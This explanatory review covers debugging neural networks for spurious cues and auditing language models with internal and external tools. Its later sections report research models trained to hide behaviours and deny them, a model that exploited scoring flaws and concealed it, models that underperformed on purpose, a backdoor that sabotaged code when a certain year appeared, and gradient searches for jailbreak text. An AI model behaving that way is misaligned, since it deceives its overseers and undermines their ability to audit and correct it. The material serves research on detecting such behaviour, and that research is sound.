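Besides predicting a network's outputs, developers who debug it need to work out why an output is wrong and what change would correct it. Suppose a company trains a network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, using equal numbers of images from two hospitals. Hospital A's scanner stamps a small mark in the corner of every image. Hospital A also treats the sickest patients, so 90% of its images show pneumonia, compared with 10% of the unmarked images from hospital B. Looking only for the mark would give the right diagnosis for 90% of the images, and the network learns to rely heavily on the mark.

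Similar faults occur in practice. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Researchers call such a cue *spurious* because it matches the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

Finding and fixing the fault takes five steps, which need different kinds of mental model.

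| Step | What the developer needs to picture | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a failure | What the network should do, including on new kinds of input | It should work just as well at a hospital with another scanner |
| Guess the cause | How data, training settings and code can go wrong | It may be using something that differs between the hospitals |
| Locate the cause | Which inputs or internal parts affect the output | Adding the mark to an unmarked image may change the answer |
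| Change something | What a particular change will do | Retraining with the mark covered should make the network rely on the lungs |
| Check for side effects | What else depends on the part that changed | The cover may hide part of a lung |

### How practitioners look for faults

Suppose the network is right for 98% of patients when the mark points to the correct diagnosis, and for 30% when it doesn't. On new images from the same two hospitals, its accuracy is

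0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 30% = 91.2%.

At a third hospital, where no images have the mark and 40% of patients have pneumonia, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 30% = 70.8%. A developer who tests only on images from the first two hospitals has no obvious failure to investigate.

Many practitioners would probably not look for hidden faults unless prompted. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 people who work with machine learning in companies and public organisations. They described a network that recognised rooms, such as kitchens and bedrooms, for blind users, and asked how each person would decide whether it was ready for release. The training pictures came from the Web, while the users would take their own. Only two participants worried that the users' pictures might differ, for example by being darker. Three-quarters of the more experienced participants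 discussed looking for hidden faults only when the interviewers prompted them. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore."

When participants did see errors, they considered possible causes in different orders. The experts first tried other network designs and training settings, and examined the contents of the images last. This saves effort when a setting is at fault, but it would delay the discovery of a scanner mark. Less experienced people tended to start with the data, because they knew more about it. They might find the mark sooner, but some assumed that better data could fix any failure. More images from hospitals A and B would not fix this one, because the mark would still predict the diagnosis just as well.

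Only three of the 18 participants tested a guess before acting on it. One described covering parts of an image to see whether the network's confidence changed. The others typically made a correction, retrained the network and checked whether it improved. Balayn and colleagues think this is probably less efficient. An improvement after retraining is weak evidence about the cause of the fault, since retraining can change many things. The participants were talking through an imaginary case, though, and might have run more tests on a network they could use.

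The evidence in Zohra and Johnson's *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) is much thinner. They interviewed four academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience, and call their findings preliminary. The four used commercial dashboards, print statements and their own scripts. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools often reveal a problem without helping people understand its cause. One interviewee complained that tutorials teach people to build networks, but "none explain what might go wrong and how to debug it". Another noticed that a network was especially bad at recognising names that seemed to come from a particular ethnic group, so they found more data with such names and retrained it. That person could guess the cause from the errors alone, which would be harder with the scanner mark.

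### A classifier that people could correct directly

There is better evidence that understanding helps people make corrections when the system is simple. In 2015, Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested *explanatory debugging*, in which a program explains each prediction and people correct the program by changing parts of the explanation. Their program sorted messages about hockey and baseball with a method called naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from separate words:

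score for hockey = log(starting odds) + sum over words of log(frequency in hockey messages ÷ frequency in baseball messages).

Suppose "puck" is eight times as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages, and "pitch" is four times as common in baseball messages as in hockey messages. If the starting odds are even, a message with one of each has odds of 8 ÷ 4, or 2 to 1, in favour of hockey. A list of the words and their weights therefore explains the prediction completely and accurately. Participants could add words, remove them or change their weights.

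Participants who had both explanations and more direct controls understood the program 52% better than people who could correct it only by labelling more messages, and fixed its mistakes up to twice as quickly. Their better mental models may not account for all of the gain in speed, since the controls may also have helped.

If the X-ray classifier worked this way, the developer would see an entry for the mark. In the training data, the mark appears on 90% of images with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so its weight would be log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. The developer could delete that entry, but a deep network doesn't have one.

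### Do saliency maps depend on what the network learned?

Saliency maps were almost the only explanation tool that Balayn's participants mentioned. A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

importance of pixel i = ∂(score for pneumonia) ÷ ∂(brightness of pixel i).

This measures how quickly the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Other methods modify the calculation, often to produce a cleaner picture.

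Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map can help with debugging only if it depends on what the network learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, even when none of the trained weights remained.

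They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training.

People can't reliably spot this problem by looking at the map. With another method, integrated gradients, a bird's shape was still visible after the weights in several groups of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. A sharply printed scanner mark has strong edges, so a map that mostly traces edges could highlight it whether or not the network uses the mark.

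A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that results of the random-weights test depend on the task. It used images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave different maps when the network's weights were random, so it passed. A method that fails the test on ordinary photographs may therefore still work elsewhere, though passing the test doesn't show that a map is correct.

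### Do people catch planted faults?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers. For one fault, they placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale.

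| Planted fault | What the maps showed | How the testers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds that matched the labels | They highlighted the background | They were unsure |
| Wrong labels on some training images | They looked much the same as with correct labels | They rejected the classifier, mainly because of its predictions |
| Random weights in the final layers | Some methods' maps hardly changed | They rejected it because of its predictions |
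| Inputs of a kind not used in training | They could look like maps from a suitable network | They rejected it because of its predictions |

The maps worked best for the spurious backgrounds, yet the testers were least decisive about that fault. Their median ratings of the faulty classifier were 2, 2 and 3 across the three kinds of map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. Most testers said the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. For the other faults, they could see that the network was naming the wrong breeds. A developer who isn't a radiologist would find it harder to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and the scanner mark produces few errors in the original data anyway.

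The 2022 study concentrated on cues that the developer doesn't already suspect. In one test, the researchers added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate the age of the bones. To confirm that a network relied on such a cue, they took images without it that the network had placed in other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched:

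spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class ÷ images tested.

If a developer added the scanner mark to 200 unmarked images that the network had classified as healthy, and it then classified 140 of them as pneumonia, the score would be 0.7. The researchers classed a network as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1. A score of 0.7 falls between those limits but would still be good reason to investigate.

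Saliency maps highlighted the hospital tag when it was in the image, but they did so even for networks that ignored the tag, so a developer could get a false alarm. When the researchers drew maps only for images without the tag, the maps gave no conclusive warning. All the methods struggled with a less visible cue, a blurred background. Adding and removing a cue shows more clearly whether a network uses it, because a network that ignores the cue will rarely change its output.

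*ExSum* (2022) points out that people who see a map highlight a watermark in one image usually conclude that the network relies on watermarks in any image that has one. A map of a single image can't establish this general claim, but a score based on 200 images can provide direct evidence. The developer still has to think of the cue before testing for it.

In the accompanying experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning system, rated classifiers of dog breeds. Some were warned about possible spurious cues. People who weren't warned gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 out of 5 when they saw any of three types of explanation, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations may have raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject it. Among those warned, only people using a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how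 much an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, so it suits people who already have a suspicion to test.

### Does finding the place show where to make the repair?

Suppose the developer confirms that the mark matters and then finds a layer that carries information about it. That layer may not be the best place to make a repair. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Their main experiment used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

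They located each fact with causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the network assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured the recovery:

tracing effect = P(correct answer with noise and restored activations) − P(correct answer with noise).

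A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. Next, the researchers edited the weights of one feed-forward layer to make the network give a chosen false answer, and calculated how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability they had achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before).

Across 652 facts, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, edits worked slightly *less* well for facts with a larger tracing effect there.

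The relationship is weak partly because editing scores averaged above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, and tracing still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. Tracing may therefore still be right about where a fact is during a forward pass. The researchers tested only simple facts and two language models, neither larger than GPT-J.

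The tests used to check edited networks for side effects would suit other repairs too. If an edit makes a network place Paris in another country, the network should give the new answer when someone rewords the question, but it should still place Marseille in France. Both behaviors need to be tested because a high rewrite score alone doesn't demonstrate either one.

### Removing the features behind a wrong answer

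In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues used what they found inside a network to repair it. They trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could match the labels by learning either profession or gender.

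The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They examined the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the modified classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, where guessing would be right half the time.

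| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing features chosen by human judgement nearly eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender. Removing 55 neurons was much less effective, giving 75.5% accuracy on profession, even though the researchers chose those neurons using the balanced data.

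But plain training on balanced data did about as well as the full repair and slightly better for the worst group. It also needed no autoencoders, which take a lot of computing power to train. The repair is most useful when a developer has no labelled examples that separate the two explanations. In the X-ray example, 10% of hospital A's patients are healthy and 10% of hospital B's have pneumonia. The company could give these rarer cases nine times the weight in training, so the mark would no longer predict the diagnosis.

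Marks and his colleagues had also built the data around gender themselves, so their experiment is weaker evidence that someone who didn't already suspect a problem would recognise which features to remove. A feature for a slight difference in image contrast might be harder to question than one for a woman's name in a biography.

Researchers have since adapted the method into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that removing features recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious cue, and 0 means that it recovers none. Applied to the table, the same idea gives

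(88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86

for removal without retraining. In the benchmark itself, however, a program chooses the features using labels for the spurious cue. It measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known cue from the rest, so a high score says little about whether a developer would discover an unknown one.

The results also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its training method consistently improved the score on a small Pythia model. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard training was slightly better when few features were active, and the new method was better when more were. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) found that, on unfamiliar kinds of data, classifiers using a language model's raw activations still did better than those using autoencoder features.

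Another approach is to look for the cue in how training changes the weights. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts a network's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and extracts the strongest directions of change. Under certain assumptions, including, roughly, that the cue and the task don't naturally go together, these directions reveal the spurious cue without any labels for it. If the assumptions don't hold, the method isn't guaranteed to work, and someone who knows the subject may have to decide whether a direction is worth removing. The method could help a developer who doesn't already suspect a particular cue, though they would still need to recognise the scanner mark when they saw it.

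### Checking the repaired network

Suppose the company retrains its network with the mark covered, and the new version is right for 88% of patients in every group. Overall accuracy on images from hospitals A and B falls from 91.2% to 88%, because the mark helped there. A developer who looked only at that figure would undo the repair. But accuracy rises from 30% to 88% for healthy patients at hospital A and patients with pneumonia at hospital B, and from 70.8% to 88% at the third hospital.

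If accuracy for those two groups had stayed low, the developer would have reason to suspect that the network was using another cue. The scanners might also differ in brightness or sharpness in ways that people could not see, and the network could use these differences to tell the hospitals apart even with the corner mark covered.

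## Does looking inside help auditors predict what a language model will do?

The company in the X-ray example could check its repair because it had the network, the images and the correct diagnoses. Outside auditors often have much less. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as far as the public knew, developers who voluntarily let outsiders audit the leading AI systems had mainly given them black-box access, which only let them send inputs and read outputs. The paper recommends white-box access, which would also let auditors read the weights and activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune the network. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and the results of the developer's own tests.

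### The case for white-box access

Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the texts that a language model might receive, so their tests can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none. The results also depend on which questions the auditors thought of. A developer who expects those questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which small changes to an input would push the output towards a harmful answer. A program can use them to find text that gets past the safeguards, often gibberish that people would be unlikely to think of. Gradients can also help attack a network whose weights are private. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an openly available model and trying the resulting text on the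 private ones. Auditors can also fine-tune a network on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

Casper and colleagues make a weaker argument for reading a network's representations. Suppose auditors worry that a language model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If a classifier can't predict the user's politics from the model's activations, they consider this stronger evidence against pandering than a set of good answers. But this kind of classifier, called a probe, might fail because it is too simple or reads the wrong layer, even if the activations encode the user's politics.

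Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not compare auditors who have internal tools with auditors who put the same effort into well-chosen questions. Several groups ran such comparisons in 2026, using AI agents in place of human auditors.

### Car buyers with hidden rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that can make internal tools look better than they are. If a language model would state its rule when asked, a tool that reveals the same rule adds nothing, but the tool will seem to have made a discovery in an experiment where nobody asks the model. The researchers therefore controlled how well each model explained itself.

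They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions by rules drawn at random, so common sense is little help in guessing the rules. In one of the three scenarios, the model reads ten facts about a car and answers whether to buy it. Five of the facts have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition), and five are numbers (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price). Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. One rule might be to buy a new car if it costs less than $50,000 and a used one if it costs more.

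A third of the models learned to give only the answer. Another third learned to give both the answer and the true reasons. The rest learned to give the right answer with reasons from a different rule, such as "yes, because the car is black and has more than 300 horsepower" when neither fact mattered.

The auditor was a pair of language models. The researchers showed GPT-5.1 ten cars and the decision on each, in some cases with one tool's output for those cars, and it wrote down what the rule seemed to be. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cars. To get reasons from a model being audited, the researchers began its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

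The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three scenarios. Only the "asking" method used the models' explanations.

| Help given to the auditor | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking for reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
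| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees (no AI auditor) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or misleading, relevance patching, a refined gradient method, helped most, but it added only about four or five points. The logit lens, autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

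The last row, which comes from an ordinary program with no access to the networks, is a reason to be careful even about relevance patching. The program generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and let them vote. Its score was within 2.6 points of relevance patching's on the models without explanations, and within 0.2 points on the misleading ones. The program had an advantage because it was designed around the fact that every rule was a decision tree. Still, its success shows that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the examples.

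Relevance patching helped more when there were fewer examples. On models with missing or misleading explanations, its advantage over using no tool grew to about 10 points when the number of examples fell from ten to three. An auditor who can send only a few queries may therefore benefit more from it.

### Why gradients helped and most other tools didn't

For each car, the gradient method starts from the difference between two scores:

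Δ = score for "yes" − score for "no".

It then scores each fact by how quickly Δ changes with that part of the input, as the simplest saliency maps do. If the rule ignores colour, a small change to the vector for "black" should hardly affect Δ, so colour gets a low score. The logit lens instead shows the words that best match an activation. A word for colour may appear because the input mentions the car's colour, whether or not colour affects the decision.

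Zhong and colleagues checked this explanation on 80 of the car-buying models, using the five facts with two values. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation in importance scores depended on which fact was being scored, and another 2% depended on whether the rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. Scores based on autoencoder features were no better than chance at showing whether the rule used a fact.

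Finding the right facts was easier than predicting decisions. When rules used four facts and the models gave no explanation, 81% of the facts GPT-5.1 named using relevance patching were in the rule, compared with 50% without a tool. But its predictions were right 61% of the time with relevance patching and 57% without a tool. Someone who knows that price matters still doesn't know whether the cut-off is $30,000 or $50,000, and a tree that uses four facts contains 15 separate tests.

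Further engineering improved the auditor's predictions only slightly. The researchers had an AI agent try 78 variations on the auditor over about 25 hours. The best was one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, and the agent found no new kind of useful signal.

### A limit on what any tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal predictor, one that makes the best possible use of whatever it has:

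gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2).

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new question for someone who already has the examples, the model's explanation and the question. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.693 nats. If a tool adds 0.005 nats, the largest possible gain is √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A gain of 10 points would require at least 0.02 nats, four times as much.

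The proof compares the ideal predictor's probability of a "yes" before and after it sees the tool's output. The gain in accuracy can't be larger than the average change in this probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits how large that change can be for a given amount of information.

The formula gives an upper limit on the gain, so a tool that adds 0.005 nats may bring none. The formula also doesn't apply directly to an imperfect auditor like GPT-5.1. A tool could improve such an auditor's score by drawing attention to a pattern already in the examples. That gain would be real, but it wouldn't show that the tool had supplied new information from inside the network.

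### Searching for a behaviour without knowing what it is

Pando's auditor knew which decision it had to predict. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor a more open-ended task, which was to discover what was wrong with a language model. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered every user, another was subtly biased towards Russia's interests, and another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally.

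For each behaviour, the researchers combined two methods of implanting it with two methods of training the model not to confess, making 56 models in all. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confessing, and on about 2% after the stronger version of that training.

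The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any matched. The researchers tested 13 set-ups, including one with chat alone, and ran each 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used no internal information. One had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the model write the *user's* next message and reached 53.2%. The third supplied the first words of the model's answer and reached 51.6%. In all three, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the techniques were no better than ordinary chat. They also require control over the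 exact text the network receives, which an auditor with only a chat window wouldn't have.

Internal tools helped on the easiest group of models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on some of the others, and on models with the stronger training against confessions they lowered success by about 4 percentage points. One internal tool, which pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

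The comparison may disadvantage some of the internal tools, because the autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all worked from the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic, the activations from those prompts may show no sign of it. The black-box tools could produce new prompts and respond to hints from the agent.

### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

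A tool can reveal a behaviour without helping the auditor identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". They also tested the tools without the auditing agent, by having a language model judge whether the tools' output contained useful clues. Some tools did well on that test but didn't help the agent.

In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write fake solutions to impossible programming problems, with the answers to the test cases built in. The agent saw autoencoder features that pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but it asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases it ignored the tool. The agent never used the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

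Internal clues could also help a lot. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 when it used autoencoder features about governance and regulation to choose its questions. But supplying the first words of the model's answers led to 15 successes, so the internal tool wasn't the only way to find the behaviour.

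Human auditors might use such clues better. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and others, 2025). Four teams of people investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this, and three of them discovered the hidden objective. Their success rate was much higher than Claude Haiku's, but the tasks were different, and results from four teams working on one model can't show how much any particular tool contributed. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, which is one reason researchers have turned to AI agents.

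In another exercise, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Queries may therefore work less well against some kinds of concealment than they did in AuditBench.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a network to have one odd behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues therefore studied behaviour that language models had learned in ordinary training (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

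For example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min.

In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After an AI investigator changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names had caused it.

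Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and used them to test whether another AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, could predict the results. The agent read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. None of these made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone did. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Some of the researchers had helped develop two of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to underrate them.

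The agent used the tools, which sometimes led it to the right answer but about as often misled it or missed the relevant information. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour. For changes that affected the behaviour, however, the descriptions identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

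This test covered only tools that read activations. It excluded gradients, the one internal method that helped in Pando, and interventions, which could come too close to running the experiment. An auditor who can query the model should just run the experiment, because changing two names and collecting 30 more answers gives better evidence than any of these predictions.

### Testing for bias by changing a concept inside the network

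An auditor who wants to know whether a language model treats men and women differently can change the pronouns in an application and compare the decisions. But the model may infer gender from other details, such as an occupation, so a test that changes only the pronouns could miss a bias. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead change the model's internal representation of gender.

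In their credit-scoring example, the model reads an applicant's financial profile and rates the risk as good or bad. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditors state a requirement, here that gender should not affect the rating.
2. They calculate a steering vector, a direction in the activations that represents gender, from separate texts with differing associations with men and women.
3. They remove explicit signs of gender from the applications.
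4. As the model processes each one, they move its activation to a neutral point along that direction and then add a chosen amount of the vector:

   new activation = neutral activation + λ × gender vector.

5. They vary λ between −1 and 1 and measure how much the ratings change. If the average change is more than negligible, the model fails the requirement.

The method consistently found that the models' simulated decisions on credit, court cases, college admissions and medical diagnoses depended substantially on protected characteristics such as gender. In some of these settings, the usual test of changing words in the input had suggested little or no bias.

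A disagreement like this doesn't show which test is right. The vector might also represent something that legitimately affects a decision, or steering might produce activations that would never occur with a real applicant. Cyberey and colleagues limited λ to the range the model normally uses and report little effect on other relevant information. They also changed the inputs in a different way and confirmed that the bias could affect real decisions. Black-box testing could therefore detect the problem, but the first test had changed the wrong words. An auditor could use steering this way to find which biases deserve a more careful set of queries.

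### Who can check a developer's internal evidence?

When a developer releases a major language model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran beforehand. Outsiders can check some of the behavioural results by sending similar questions to the product, but they usually can't check claims about the model's activations. For example, Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified its input as a possible test. Anthropic had also trained the model and built the tool that read its activations, and it interpreted the results itself.

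To judge such evidence, a reader would need to know how often the tool detects a suspicion that is really there, how often it gives a false alarm, and whether a bad result would have delayed the release. The developer can answer these questions, but confirming the answers requires independent access. Investigators can lack that access even after a serious incident. For example, METR's investigators could not query the main language model involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

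Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. Auditors could run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. Remote access is hard to design, because an auditor who can request enough of the model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct the weights.

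### False reassurance from inside and outside

Auditors who rely on behaviour alone can seriously misjudge a model that behaves well only under test conditions. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which the year mentioned in a prompt determined whether a model wrote secure or sabotaged code. Safety training did not remove the behaviour, and an auditor who never mentioned the year that triggered the sabotage would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, a simple probe of the activations detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and a probe might not work as well on deception that arose in ordinary training.

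An internal search can also give false reassurance. Barez and colleagues imagine a report that no "deception circuit" was found, based on an analysis of 30% of a network's computation. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the network contains such a circuit. Suppose also that it could equally well be anywhere, and that the analysis would certainly detect it in the part examined. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

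(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.072.

The search should therefore lower the auditor's estimate from 10% to only about 7%. Real tools also miss things in the parts they examine, which would make the reduction even smaller. Nobody knows how to measure what share of a large network's computation an analysis has covered.

The greater danger is that auditors will do less behavioural testing when an internal analysis finds no problems. The analysis can also use up money that could pay for more tests. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a language model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of GPU hours. In the 2026 comparisons, putting more effort into better queries usually helped AI auditors more than the internal tools did, so there is little support for cutting queries to pay for those tools.

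Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they examined and with which tools. For example, researchers might report that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that the network has none. A regulator can then ask about the other 90%.
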